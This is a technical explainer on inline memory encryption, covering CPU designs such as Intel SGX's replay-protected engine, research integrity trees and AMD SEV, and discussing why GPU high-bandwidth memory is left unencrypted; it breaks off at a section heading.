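# Memory encryption at accelerator bandwidth: CPU designs, GPU proposals and why HBM is left unencrypted

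## What memory encryption protects, and how GPUs are connected to their memory

Memory encryption scrambles data as it leaves a processor for external memory and restores it on the way back, so that someone who taps the wires in between reads only ciphertext. Inline memory encryption does this in hardware on the processor die, for every read and write, without involving software. Server CPUs have had it since the mid-2010s. The fastest graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. These GPUs leave data in HBM unencrypted, even in the confidential-computing mode that vendors sell as protection from the machine's operator.

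One explanation for leaving HBM unencrypted is that encryption takes silicon, power and time, and HBM moves far more data per second than any CPU's memory. Another is that wires inside a package are hard to tap. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what encryption can and cannot do for data in memory, and where a GPU's memory wires run.

### The attacker at the memory wires

Almost all the data a processor works on is stored outside its die. AMD's specification page for the Instinct MI455X, an AI accelerator that went on sale on 23 July 2026, lists 432 GB of memory and 192 MB of level-2 cache, more than 2,000 times as much memory as cache. A customer who rents such a machine from a cloud company may not want the company to see the data moving between the chip and its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware isolation to prevent the machine's owner and operating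 system from reading or changing the code and data inside it. This keeps the company's software out, but does not by itself protect the data from a technician who opens the case.

*SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for lower-overhead protection of server memory, describes a typical version of this attacker. Only the processor chip is trusted. The attacker can listen to the memory bus, change the data travelling along it, or swap the memory itself. To do this, the attacker could insert a device called a bus probe between processor and memory, or use a memory module with a malicious chip on it. (The press often calls a bus probe an interposer, a word that chip engineers use for something else.) The attacker can also work without a live signal. Memory chips hold their contents briefly after the power goes off, so an attacker can pull a module out, keep it,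 and plug it back in later with the old contents.

Encrypting data does not hide which addresses a program uses, how busy the bus is, or how much power the chip draws, all of which leak information. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues exclude these leaks, as well as attacks on circuits inside a package. To attack those circuits, someone would have to desolder the package, strip away layers, and tap wires at micron or nanometre scale while the system kept running at full speed. Excluding such attacks follows earlier work and rests on a judgement about difficulty that they did not test. They were considering an ordinary server's processor and memory chips, not HBM, but people give much the same reason for leaving HBM unencrypted.

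An attacker with access to the wires can do three kinds of harm. They can read the data, which encryption is meant to keep secret. They can alter the data, so that the program computes with values it never wrote. No cipher can stop someone from changing a voltage on a wire, so the aim is to detect the change. They can also put back a value that the program wrote earlier. Replay protection guards against this by ensuring that memory returns the latest value written.

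### Secrecy: AES in two modes

Nearly all memory encryption uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a block cipher that turns 16 bytes into 16 other bytes through 10 to 14 rounds of substitution and mixing. Under a given key, the same input always gives the same output. Most CPUs fetch memory in 64-byte blocks, each of which takes four AES operations. An AES circuit can accept a new input every clock cycle, but each input takes several cycles to process.

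If AES alone were applied to each 16-byte block of memory, any two blocks of zeros would have the same ciphertext, and an eavesdropper could map the empty regions without breaking the encryption. The two modes in common use prevent this in different ways.

In counter mode, AES never touches the data. The hardware keeps a number for each memory block, the counter or version number, and raises it by one at every write. It encrypts the block's address together with the counter, which yields a keystream, and combines the keystream with the data by exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that flips a data bit wherever the keystream has a 1. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, a memory-protection scheme for accelerators, give the formula, which in words is:

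ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ counter)

The symbol ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Decryption repeats the same operation, because flipping the same bits twice restores them. None of the inputs to AES depend on the data, so on a read the processor can start AES as soon as it knows the address and the counter, while it waits for the ciphertext. When the ciphertext arrives, the processor only has to apply the exclusive-or.

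The counters add the overhead. A program on a general-purpose processor may write any block any number of times, so the processor needs a separate counter for each block, and the counters do not fit on the chip. Hua and colleagues cite Intel's SGX, an early commercial TEE, which used a 56-bit version number for every 64-byte block and so added 11% to storage and memory traffic. If a block's counter is not in an on-chip cache, the processor has to fetch it first and loses much of the head start. A counter must also never repeat for the same address under the same key. If two pieces of data share a keystream, the exclusive-or of their ciphertexts equals the exclusive-or of the data, so an eavesdropper who can guess one piece can compute the other. When a counter reaches its maximum, the processor must therefore change the key and re-encrypt the data.

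AES-XTS does without counters:

ciphertext = AES(key 1, data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

T is a mask that the hardware computes from the address with a second key and adjusts for each 16-byte piece. The hardware can compute the mask before the data arrives, but the main AES operation needs the ciphertext as its input on a read, so every read from memory waits for a full pass through AES after the data has arrived. In return, AES-XTS doesn't need to store or fetch any extra data. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues found it substantially faster than counter mode overall, and they cite Intel's TME and AMD's SEV as products that encrypt the entire memory this way.

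In exchange, AES-XTS gives up a little secrecy. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who watches an address over time can tell when its value returns to an earlier one. Counter mode prevents this because the counter changes with each write.

### MACs, and a balance that comes back

Neither mode detects tampering. In counter mode, flipping one bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, so an attacker who knows where a number is stored in memory can change chosen bits of it. Under AES-XTS, the same flip scrambles the whole 16-byte block on decryption, and the program uses the corrupted data.

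To detect changes the processor stores a message authentication code (MAC) with each block: a short tag, often 8 bytes for 64 bytes of data, that it computes with a secret key. In the version that Hua and colleagues describe,

MAC = H(key, ciphertext, address ‖ counter)

where H is a keyed hash function. A design without counters leaves the last term out. On every read the processor computes the tag afresh and compares it with the stored one. An attacker without the key cannot make a valid tag for altered data, and because the address goes into the calculation, they cannot move a valid block to a different place either. At 8 bytes in 64, the tags take up another 12.5%. Counters, MACs and whatever else the protection keeps in memory beside the data go by the name of security metadata, and much of the engineering in this field consists of making them smaller or fetching them less often.

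Suppose a bank's server keeps a customer's balance at address 4096. On Monday the balance is 900. Memory holds an encrypted block and its MAC, and an attacker with a bus probe copies both without being able to read either. On Tuesday the customer withdraws 880, and the processor writes a new block and MAC for a balance of 20. The next time the processor reads address 4096, the attacker supplies Monday's block and MAC. The processor computes the MAC over Monday's ciphertext and address 4096, and it matches because the processor itself created that block and MAC for that address. The check passes, and the block decrypts to 900.

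Counter mode does not prevent this replay if the counter is stored in the same memory, because the attacker can restore Monday's counter along with the rest. With counter mode, the replay also compromises secrecy. Suppose Monday's counter was 7 and Tuesday's was 8. After the replay, the processor reads 7, so its next write uses 8 again, with the same keystream as on Tuesday. The attacker can then compare the two ciphertexts and learn which bits of the two balances differ.

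The processor needs some record that the attacker cannot reach. For a small memory, it could keep all the counters on the chip. For a large one, it usually uses an integrity tree, a tree of tags or counters whose root stays on the chip. Walking from a block up towards the root requires extra memory accesses.

Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues note that a replay attacker must track individual addresses, remember what each one held, and return the old data and its MAC to exactly the same place. They consider it impractical to do this from software by disturbing memory cells, as in the Rowhammer attack, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Rowhammer attacks had flipped fewer than ten bits in a line, and a replay needs every bit of both the data and the MAC to be right. In their account, a replay requires physical access to the memory or its wires, so the position of those wires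 matters a good deal.

### Where the wires run

A server CPU uses DDR memory on modules (DIMMs) that plug into slots on the motherboard. A signal from the CPU die passes through the package and its socket, runs several centimetres across the circuit board, and then goes through the memory slot's contacts and the module's wiring to reach a DRAM chip. Each DRAM chip handles only 4, 8 or 16 bits at a time, so a module groups several of them into a rank that works in lockstep. Large modules add buffer chips between the slot and the DRAM. Registered modules buffer the commands and addresses, and load-reduced modules buffer the data too. Someone who opens the case can reach all of this. The slot is the easiest place to connect, because an adapter between the module and the slot needs no soldering on the motherboard.

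Graphics cards and some data-centre GPUs use GDDR, a kind of DRAM made for graphics. Its chips are soldered to the circuit board in a ring around the GPU and connected to it by short copper traces. These traces are still outside any package, but there is no slot, so an attacker has to lift a chip and fit something underneath it, or find a trace to contact, and then keep the signal clean. The signal is also faster than on a server CPU. NVIDIA's April 2025 datasheet for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition lists a 512-bit memory interface and 1,597 GB/s, or about 25 gigabits per second on each data wire. AMD specifies 8 to 12.8 gigabits per second per wire for the EPYC 9996, a current server CPU.

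With HBM, the data wires stay inside the package and do not come out onto the circuit board. Each HBM stack is made of several DRAM dies placed on top of one another and joined by vertical connections through the silicon. The stack and the GPU die sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer that carries the wires between them over a distance of millimetres. The data wires also stay inside newer packages, which use small silicon bridges where the wiring is densest instead of one full sheet of silicon.

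HBM gets its bandwidth from having many wires. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* lists 1,024 data bits per stack for older generations and 2,048 for HBM4, the newest, and a maximum bandwidth per stack that has risen from 460 GB/s in HBM2E to 3.3 TB/s. The MI455X has twelve HBM4 stacks, which gives it a 24,576-bit bus, or about 25,000 traces inside one package. Each trace is fairly slow, carrying roughly 7.6 gigabits per second, less than a third of the rate on the RTX PRO 6000. HBM is therefore hard to tap because of the wires' small size and location. Their speed adds little difficulty, and an attacker would not need to tap all of them.

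### Channels, sectors and error-correcting bits

Processors divide their memory into channels that work independently, each with its own data and command wires. The EPYC 9996 has 16 channels. A single HBM4 stack has 32, each 64 bits wide, so the MI455X, with twelve stacks, has 384. Its two main dies hold six memory controllers each, one per stack, and the chip ordinarily spreads consecutive addresses over all twelve stacks so that a large transfer uses them all at once. An eavesdropper can tap one channel with a few dozen contacts instead of thousands, but gets only the slices of data that pass through it. Encryption hardware has to be duplicated many times, typically beside each memory controller, and each copy needs enough throughput for its share of the traffic.

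GPUs also fetch memory in different units from CPUs. A GPU's cache line is usually 128 bytes, divided into four 32-byte sectors, and the GPU fetches only the sectors a program needs. This works for AES because each sector is two AES blocks, but it is a poor fit for MACs. An 8-byte tag for every sector adds 25% to the data. One tag for the whole line adds only 6.25%, but then the GPU has to fetch all four sectors to check one.

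Servers already store and transfer extra bits with their data so that they can correct accidental memory errors, using an error-correcting code (ECC). On a server module, additional DRAM chips store these check bits and additional wires carry them, classically 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data. ECC offers no security by itself because it uses no secret key, so an attacker who changes the data can compute the matching check bits. But a 64-byte block has 8 bytes of check bits, the size of a common MAC, and they arrive without a separate fetch. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues describe how Intel's TDX (a more recent TEE) and an academic design called SafeGuard store both the MAC and the error-correction bits in the ECC chips, so the MAC needs no additional storage or traffic. The MI455X and the RTX PRO 6000 both have ECC, according to their makers, but the space available for a MAC depends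 on how many of the check bits error correction needs.

### How much data the wires carry

The table gives peak memory bandwidth per processor for one server CPU and five GPUs as of late 2026. NVIDIA's H100 product page also lists a second version, the H100 NVL, with 94 GB of memory and 3.9 TB/s of bandwidth. NVIDIA gives a total of 64 TB/s for a server with eight B200 GPUs, or 8 TB/s each. Lenovo Press lists 7.7 TB/s for the B200 in a different server format.

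| Processor | Memory | Where it sits | Capacity | Peak bandwidth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9996 (CPU) | DDR5 | modules in sockets | depends on modules | 1.02 or 1.64 TB/s, by module type | AMD |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR7 | circuit board | 96 GB | 1.60 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | HBM3 | package | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA B200 | HBM3e | package | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | NVIDIA |
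| NVIDIA Rubin | HBM4 | package | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | NVIDIA |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | HBM4 | package | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | AMD |

Many articles still give a higher figure for Rubin. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) reported 22.2 TB/s from the CES trade show in January. NVIDIA's June datasheet listed 22 TB/s and marked the values as preliminary, and in July NVIDIA repeated "up to 22 TB/s" in a post on the chip's architecture. NVIDIA cut the figure in October, and its product page now lists 19.2 TB/s. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), a representative told Wccftech that the earlier specifications had been preliminary targets and that the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production. The total for the eight-GPU server fell by a larger proportion, from 176 to 130 TB/s, which leaves about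 16 TB/s per GPU. AMD's lead over Rubin, which ServeTheHome had called slight, is now about 21%.

CPU bandwidth has been rising too. Tom's Hardware puts the previous generation of AMD's server CPUs at 576 GB/s per socket. With the fastest modules, the EPYC 9996 has nearly three times that, slightly more than the RTX PRO 6000 gets from GDDR7. AMD's page for the EPYC also lists Infinity Guard, a bundle of security features that includes memory encryption. If that encryption keeps pace with the fastest modules, an inline engine for a GDDR7 card of this class needs no more throughput than a CPU on sale today already has. Every 16 bytes take one AES operation, so the EPYC socket at its fastest needs about 100 billion operations per second, but Rubin, which uses HBM, would need 1.2 trillion.

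## Replay-protected encryption from research processors to Intel SGX, 2000 to 2018

The first designers of secure processors wanted replay protection as well as encryption throughput. Replay protection is difficult because it adds memory traffic. To check that a block is the latest version, the processor has to fetch other data from memory along with the block. Most of the progress between 2000 and 2018 was in reducing these extra fetches.

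### From a tree over the data to a tree over the counters

XOM, a processor design that Stanford researchers published in 2000, gave every memory block a MAC that covered its contents and address. Rogers, Chhabra and colleagues point out in *Using Address Independent Seed Encryption and Bonsai Merkle Trees* (2007) that this still leaves memory open to replay. AEGIS, which a group at MIT published in 2003, prevented replay with a Merkle tree over memory.

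In a Merkle tree, each data block has a MAC, each group of those MACs has its own MAC, and so on up to a single root, which the processor keeps in an on-chip register. To restore an old value, such as Monday's bank balance, an attacker must also restore the old MAC for that block and every old MAC above it. The attack fails because the attacker cannot change the root.

This works, but it adds a lot of memory traffic. In *VAULT*, a 2018 redesign of such trees, Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian calculate the overhead for 16 GB of memory. Eight 8-byte tags fit in a 64-byte block, so each level is an eighth the size of the one below it, and the tree has ten levels. One read therefore becomes eleven. A write needs nearly twice as many memory accesses as a read, because the processor has to read all the ancestors and then write them back. The processor can hide the delay by fetching the levels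 in parallel and using data before it has been verified, but this doesn't reduce the traffic. Taassori and colleagues note that a program that already fills the memory channel would run eleven times slower.

Caching tree nodes on the chip shortens the walk. Once the processor has verified a cached node, an attacker can't tamper with it, so later walks can stop there as if they had reached the root. But the nodes leave less cache space for the program. In a simulation by Rogers and colleagues, tree nodes filled 32% of a 1 MB level-2 cache on average, and almost half for the worst programs.

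Suh, Clarke and colleagues, the MIT group behind AEGIS, also tried to avoid the hash-tree walk. Their hardware keeps running hashes of everything the processor writes to memory and everything it reads back, and compares them later, so one check covers a long sequence of accesses. This adds little overhead if the checks are rare. Rogers and colleagues object that a program can then act on replayed data long before the hardware detects the replay.

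Encryption itself also slowed the early designs, because every read had to wait for AES. Rogers and colleagues cite slowdowns of almost 17% on average and up to 35%. Counter mode avoids most of this delay if the counter is already on the chip, so designers wanted small counters, because more of them fit in the cache.

One option is to use a single counter for the whole memory and increase it at every write. A 32-bit counter runs out within minutes, and the processor must then re-encrypt all of memory. A 64-bit counter avoids this problem, but the processor must store the counter value from each block's last write, which adds 12.5% to the data.

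Yan, Englender and colleagues (2006), in *Improving Cost, Performance, and Security of Memory Encryption and Authentication*, instead split the counter into two parts. The 64 blocks of a 4 KB page share one 64-bit major counter, and each block has a 7-bit minor counter. The two are joined end to end to form the number that goes into AES. Since 64 + 64 × 7 = 512 bits, the counters for a whole page fit in one 64-byte block. A single fetch brings in counters for 64 data blocks, compared with eight for full 64-bit counters, and counter storage falls to 1.6% of the data size.

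Split counters have a cost of their own, which comes when a minor counter overflows. After 128 writes to one block, the processor raises the major counter, sets all 64 minor counters back to zero and re-encrypts the page, which takes 64 reads and 64 writes. A program that writes to the same block over and over therefore causes about one extra memory access per write. If it spreads its writes evenly over the page, the extra comes to less than 2%. (GPU designers later took up the same idea.)

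Rogers and colleagues then noticed that counters make most of the Merkle tree unnecessary. If the MAC of each block covers the ciphertext, the address and the counter, an attacker who cannot alter the counter cannot replay an old block. In the bank example, the counter was 7 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday. An attacker who puts back Monday's ciphertext and MAC fails because the processor recomputes the MAC with 8, while Monday's MAC was computed with 7. The tree therefore only has to protect the counters, and the data blocks and their MACs can stay outside it. Because the counters are one sixty-fourth the size of the data, the tree over them is much smaller and has fewer levels. Rogers and colleagues called it a Bonsai Merkle tree.

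In simulations of 21 programs from the SPEC 2000 benchmark suite, encryption with a standard Merkle tree slowed the programs by 12.1% on average, and the same encryption with a Bonsai tree slowed them by 1.8%. The simulated system had 1 GB of memory and used 16-byte MACs. Tree nodes filled 32% of the cache with the standard tree and 2% with the Bonsai tree. The memory bus was busy 14% of the time without protection, 24% with the standard tree and 16% with the Bonsai tree. These good results come from programs that left the bus idle most of the time, so extra accesses seldom had to queue. The simulated processor also let instructions finish before their checks did. The MACs still took up a fifth of memory, because the Bonsai tree shrinks only the levels above the counters.

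If the physical address is an input to AES, the processor has to re-encrypt a page whenever the operating system moves it to disk and back, because the page usually returns to a different address. In the same paper, Rogers and colleagues replaced the address with a page number that the hardware never reuses, so the page and its counters can move without re-encryption.

### What Intel built

Henson and Taylor's survey, *Memory Encryption* (2013), found that researchers had explored the hardware designs mainly in simulation and that no commodity processor included them. Intel changed this with SGX, which arrived in its Skylake generation of Core processors. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) explains the circuit that protects SGX's memory. Gueron's journal article of the same year, *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors*, describes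 it as the first protection of this kind in a widely deployed general-purpose processor.

SGX lets an application isolate code and data in an enclave, Intel's name for this sort of TEE. The processor hashes the enclave's contents as it loads and can later attest to a remote party that this code is running. Gueron shows why this attestation depends on replay protection. Without it, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its encrypted memory and MACs, then load the genuine enclave and overwrite it with the recorded data. Every MAC would match, and the processor would run the forged code while still reporting the genuine enclave's identity.

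The encryption engine extends the memory controller and handles only the traffic to one reserved region, whose size the machine fixes at boot. The default is 128 MB, and the design supports at most 256 MB. Of the 128 MB, 96 MB holds enclave data, 24 MB holds the counters and MACs for that data, and a little under 2 MB holds the tree above the counters. The rest is padding that aligns these structures so that the hardware can find a block's MAC, counter and tree nodes by rearranging the bits of its address.

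The engine encrypts with AES in counter mode, using a 128-bit key and the formula in the previous section. Each 64-byte block has a 56-bit version number that changes with every write. To update it, the engine shifts the bits one place and flips four of them if a 1 drops off the end. This takes a smaller circuit than an adder, and the version goes through every 56-bit value except zero before it repeats.

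The MAC is also 56 bits long. The engine divides the block into eight 64-bit words, multiplies each by a secret 64-bit key of its own and combines the products by exclusive-or. It then masks the result with AES:

MAC = (word₀ ⊗ k₀ ⊕ … ⊕ word₇ ⊗ k₇) ⊕ AES(key 2, address ‖ version)

Here ⊗ is a multiplication without carries, which needs little circuitry, and the engine keeps only the lowest 56 bits of each part. Including encryption, each block needs five AES operations and ten multiplications (eight for the words and two to bring the result back to 64 bits). The engine has one AES unit and one multiplier, each completing one operation per cycle at no more than 3.2 GHz. Even if no tree node ever needs checking, the multiplier limits the engine to about 20 GB/s of data, whereas NVIDIA's Rubin moves data to and from its memory nearly a thousand times as fast.

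The design packs each tree node into one 64-byte block. Eight 56-bit counters take 448 of the 512 bits. The remaining 64 bits have room for the node's own 56-bit MAC, which the engine splits into eight 7-bit pieces and stores beside the counters. One fetch therefore brings in both the counters and the MAC needed to check them. Each node's MAC covers its eight counters and one counter in the parent node, which links the levels of the tree. Version numbers sit in nodes of the same form. Data blocks have no spare room, so their MACs go into separate blocks, eight to a block. The root counters sit in 4 KB of memory on the processor die.

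If any MAC fails to match, the engine locks the memory controller and discards the data before it reaches the cache. The machine hangs until someone reboots it, and the engine then starts with new random keys. An uncorrected memory error in the region would have the same effect as an attack. A short MAC is acceptable because an attacker gets only one guess per boot. Gueron calculates that even with a boot every millisecond, a successful forgery would take about two million years.

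### One read and one write

When a program in an enclave reads a block that is not in the processor's caches, and the engine holds none of the relevant counters, the engine fetches six blocks from memory: the data, the block with the data's MAC, the block with its version number, and one node from each of the three tree levels above that. It reads the top counter from its on-die memory and uses it to check the highest node's MAC. It then uses a counter from that node to check the next one down, and so on to the version number, which it needs to check and decrypt the data. The processor receives the data only if every check succeeds.

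The engine has a small cache for version numbers and tree counters, and it stops walking up the tree at the first one it finds there. If the version number is cached, a read takes two memory accesses, one for the data and one for its MAC. If the walk has to go one level higher, the read takes three. The engine does not cache the MACs of data blocks, so even with perfect caching each read generates twice the traffic of an unprotected one.

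A write changes every level of the tree, because a new version number requires a new MAC for the node that holds it, which requires a new counter in the parent. In the best case, with the counters cached, the engine writes two blocks, the data and its MAC. With nothing cached, it first reads the version block and three tree nodes, then writes all four back along with the data and the MAC, for a total of ten accesses. In Gueron's simplified illustrative procedure, the engine also reads and checks the old data and its MAC before overwriting them, which would bring the total to twelve.

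The reads before a write prevent replay attacks. Each node has one MAC for eight counters, and the engine recomputes that MAC when any of them changes. If an attacker had restored an old value of a neighbouring counter and the engine recomputed the MAC without first checking the node, the new MAC would make the old value pass verification, and the attacker could replay the neighbour's data undetected.

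### Five per cent, until the region fills up

Gueron measured how much SGX slowed a program on an engineering sample of a Skylake processor. The program was 445.gobmk, a benchmark from the SPEC 2006 suite that plays the board game Go. Gueron ran it on ten input files, once without SGX and once inside an enclave, under a small library operating system called Graphene. It ran 2.2% to 14% slower in the enclave, with an average slowdown of 5.5%. The slowdown varied mostly because some inputs made the program access memory more often than others. One input caused 979 million cache misses and another caused 549 million.

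Gueron chose this test to isolate the engine's overhead from the other overheads of SGX. The whole enclave fitted in the protected region, rarely switched in or out of enclave mode, and did no input or output. The 5.5% is therefore a fair estimate of the engine's overhead for such a program, but a poor one for programs that use memory heavily, and it does not apply to enclaves larger than 96 MB.

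When a program needs a page that is outside the protected region, SGX has to page. The operating system picks a page to move out, the engine decrypts it, and the processor encrypts it again under a different scheme, with one MAC for the whole page and a second tree to protect the pages outside. The page the program needs is then brought in the same way. Meanwhile the enclave has to stop, hand control to the operating system and start again. Taassori and colleagues report that an access inside the region takes about 200 cycles and one that needs paging takes about 40,000. Over 21 programs from two benchmark suites, paging and protection together made their simulated SGX machine 5.55 times slower than an unprotected one. Eleos, a software system that avoids the trips through the operating system, reduced the slowdown to 2.43 times.

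Paging especially slows in-memory databases. Kim, Jeon and Huh (2019) studied key-value stores, which hold many small items and look them up one at a time by key. These stores need far more memory than SGX could protect, and they typically access a few bytes at scattered addresses, so the processor moves a whole page to read one pointer.

### Why not just make the region bigger?

Taassori and colleagues asked this, and allowed that some of the reasons may be known only to Intel's engineers. The ones they could identify include the depth of the tree and the space it takes up, and both follow from arithmetic. A 7-byte version number for every 64 bytes of data adds 10.9%, the 11% that Hua and colleagues cite. In practice it is 12.5%, because every eight version numbers share their block with a MAC. Each level above is an eighth of the level below. The table applies this to 128 MiB of data and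 to 288 GiB, roughly the memory of a Rubin GPU, and stops at the first level that fits in SGX's 4 KB of on-die memory. (A MiB is 2²⁰ bytes and a GiB 2³⁰.)

| Level | For 128 MiB of data | For 288 GiB of data |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | 16 MiB | 36 GiB |
| Tree level 0 | 2 MiB | 4.5 GiB |
| Tree level 1 | 256 KiB | 576 MiB |
| Tree level 2 | 32 KiB | 72 MiB |
| Tree level 3 | 4 KiB, on the die | 9 MiB |
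| Tree level 4 | | 1.1 MiB |
| Tree level 5 | | 144 KiB |
| Tree level 6 | | 18 KiB |
| Tree level 7 | | 2.3 KiB, on the die |

With more than two thousand times as much data, the tree needs only four more levels, so a read with nothing cached goes from six accesses to ten. A chip could restore the shorter walk by keeping the 9 MiB level in on-die memory instead of the 2.3 KiB one. That is far too much for a laptop processor's memory controller but conceivable for a large accelerator. For the 432 GB of AMD's MI455X, the same level would take 13.5 MiB, about 7% of the size of its level-2 cache.

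The storage overhead grows in proportion to the data, and caching does not reduce it. For 288 GiB of data, the version numbers and tree take about 41 GiB, and the data's MACs take another 36 GiB. If the data and its metadata had to fit into 288 GiB together, about 227 GiB would be left for the data.

Traffic depends on how well the caches work. Taassori and colleagues simulated SGX's tree over the whole of a 16 GB memory, which eliminated paging, but programs still ran 1.71 times slower than without protection. This slowdown is much larger than Gueron's 5.5%, partly because the tree is larger and partly because many of these programs use memory much more heavily than gobmk does.

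### Three redesigns in 2018

In 2018 researchers published several ways of extending replay protection to a server's whole memory. For one of these, VAULT, Taassori and colleagues started from the split counter and asked how far up the tree it could be used. With 64 small counters in every node, a tree over 64 GB has five levels, counting up to a single block, while SGX's has ten. But each write raises a counter at every level up to the first one in the cache, so the counters in a node high in the tree rise with writes to everything below it. Small counters there would overflow constantly, and each overflow forces the processor to recompute the MACs of all the nodes underneath.

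So VAULT uses larger counters higher in the tree. The lowest nodes hold 64 counters each, nodes in the next level hold 32, and nodes in all levels above that hold 16 counters of 24 bits each. A tree for 64 GB has seven levels. To make room for 7-bit counters in the lowest nodes, VAULT drops their MACs and encrypts the nodes instead, with a counter from the parent as part of the key. A tampered node then decrypts to random counters, and the data's own MAC check fails. The extra decryption adds 40 to 80 cycles to verification.

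VAULT also reduces the space taken by MACs, by then the largest part of the metadata. If the processor can compress a 64-byte block by 8 bytes, the MAC fits in the freed space and arrives with the data. Blocks that do not compress share one MAC in groups of four, so checking one requires reading the other three. The metadata took 4.7% of memory in total, and programs ran 1.5 times slower than without protection. That is 3.7 times faster than SGX with paging, but only modestly better than the 1.71 times slowdown expected if SGX's own tree covered all of memory. How well a block compresses also reveals something about its contents, though Taassori and colleagues knew of no attack that used this.

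*SYNERGY* (Saileshwar, Nair and colleagues, 2018) puts the MACs in the server module's error-correction chip, as TDX and SafeGuard do, so that they arrive with the data. The MACs then detect accidental errors as well as tampering. To correct accidental errors, the processor uses a parity, the exclusive-or of what the module's nine chips hold, to rebuild the contents of any one chip that fails. On memory-intensive programs, the design was 20% faster than a protected memory with ordinary error correction, and Saileshwar and colleagues calculated that it was 185 times more reliable.

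Largely the same team addressed the remaining parts, the counters and the tree above them, in a second paper that year, *Morphable Counters* (Saileshwar, Nair and colleagues, 2018). They wanted to fit 128 counters into a 64-byte block. A naive layout leaves 3 bits for each counter, so a counter can overflow after eight writes, and each overflow requires 256 memory accesses. In their simulations, these overflows outweighed the gain from the smaller tree, and programs ran 28% slower than with 64 counters per block.

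But Saileshwar and colleagues found that, in 27 of 28 workloads, more than three quarters of counter overflows happened in blocks where the program was using either less than a quarter of the counters or all of them. They designed a format for each case, and the hardware switches between the formats as the counters change.

When few counters are in use, a 128-bit map marks the nonzero ones, which share the remaining 256 bits. Sixteen active counters get 16 bits each. Once more than 64 are active, all 128 get 3 bits, and the hardware avoids overflows by moving the base. For example, with a base of 100, small counters of 5, 6 and 7 represent true values of 105, 106 and 107. Since 7 is the most that 3 bits can hold, the hardware can change the base to 105 and the counters to 0, 1 and 2. The true values stay the same, so nothing needs to be re-encrypted, and the largest counter can grow again.

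The table gives Saileshwar and colleagues' results for 16 GB of memory. Levels are counted from above the version numbers up to a single block. The figure of nine levels for SGX follows from its eight-way branching.

| Design | Counters for encryption | Tree above them | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX's tree, extended to 16 GB | 2 GB | 292 MB | 9 |
| VAULT | 256 MB | 8.5 MB | 6 |
| Split counters, 64 to a block throughout | 256 MB | 4 MB | 4 |
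| Morphable Counters | 128 MB | 1 MB | 3 |

When every design stored its MACs as Synergy does, Morphable Counters ran 6.3% faster on average than plain split counters with 64 counters in every node, and 13.5% faster than VAULT. The plain design also beat VAULT, although Taassori and colleagues had rejected it for fear of overflows. In these simulations, its overflows added only about 0.07 memory accesses per data access. VAULT almost eliminated overflows, but it lost more performance to its deeper tree than it gained by avoiding them.

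Tree depth was largely no longer the problem. A Morphable Counters tree covering 288 GiB would have levels of 18 MiB and 144 KiB, plus one of about 1 KiB that fits on the die. If the MAC arrived with the data, a read with nothing cached would take four memory accesses instead of ten.

The counters are harder to eliminate. Even packed 128 to a block, they would occupy 2.25 GiB, far too much for any on-chip cache, and programs that jump around in memory often fail to find the counters they need in the cache. In simulations by Saileshwar and colleagues, Morphable Counters still needed about one extra memory access for every two data accesses. The same programs ran about 40% faster without protection than with split counters, so a 6.3% improvement closed only a small part of the gap. The MACs matter at least as much. When Saileshwar and colleagues moved them from the error-correction chip back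 into ordinary memory, both designs slowed down by 29%.

These figures come from simulated CPUs with two memory channels. Intel shipped none of the three designs in SGX, and it left out the tree when it extended SGX to server-sized memories.

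## Encrypting all CPU memory without replay protection, from 2016

Extending the SGX tree to a server's whole memory would have slowed programs and taken up a large share of that memory. AMD avoided both problems by leaving the tree out. In August 2016, it presented an encryption scheme for server processors that covers all of memory and stores no extra data alongside the contents (AMD, 2016). Intel published a similar scheme in December 2017 and had rebuilt SGX on it by 2021. These schemes add little more than a short delay to each access, but they do not stop an attacker with access to the memory wires from putting back old data.

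### AMD's engines and a key for each virtual machine

AMD calls the basic scheme Secure Memory Encryption (SME). *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) describes an AES engine in each of the processor's memory controllers, which encrypts writes and decrypts reads with a 128-bit key. A small security processor on the same chip generates a new random key at every reset and keeps it in registers that software on the main cores cannot read. The engine also mixes the physical address into the encryption, as AES-XTS does, so a block that an attacker moves to another address decrypts to garbage.

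The operating system chooses which pages to encrypt by setting one bit in their physical addresses. If the operating system does not support this, a BIOS setting called Transparent SME encrypts all memory. Kaplan and colleagues expect the delay from encryption to affect overall performance very little, and note that unencrypted pages generally avoid it.

Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) uses the same engines with a separate key for each virtual machine. A cloud server runs several customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, the software that starts them and divides the hardware among them. Traditionally, the hypervisor can read all of their memory. Under SEV, data is still plaintext in the processor's caches, but each piece is tagged with the number of the virtual machine that owns it, and the processor gives it only to that virtual machine. When the data leaves for memory, the tag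 selects the key that encrypts it, so a hypervisor that reads a virtual machine's memory gets ciphertext. Virtual machines leave a few pages unencrypted to exchange data with disks and network cards.

SEV let the hypervisor write to a guest's memory. Without the key, the hypervisor could not insert data of its choice, but it could copy the ciphertext of Monday's bank balance and put it back on Tuesday. SEV has no MAC to check, and because the key and address are unchanged, the old ciphertext decrypts correctly to Monday's balance of 900. AMD (2020) acknowledges that it designed SEV assuming a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might have bugs but would not deliberately attack its guests.

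### A table of page owners

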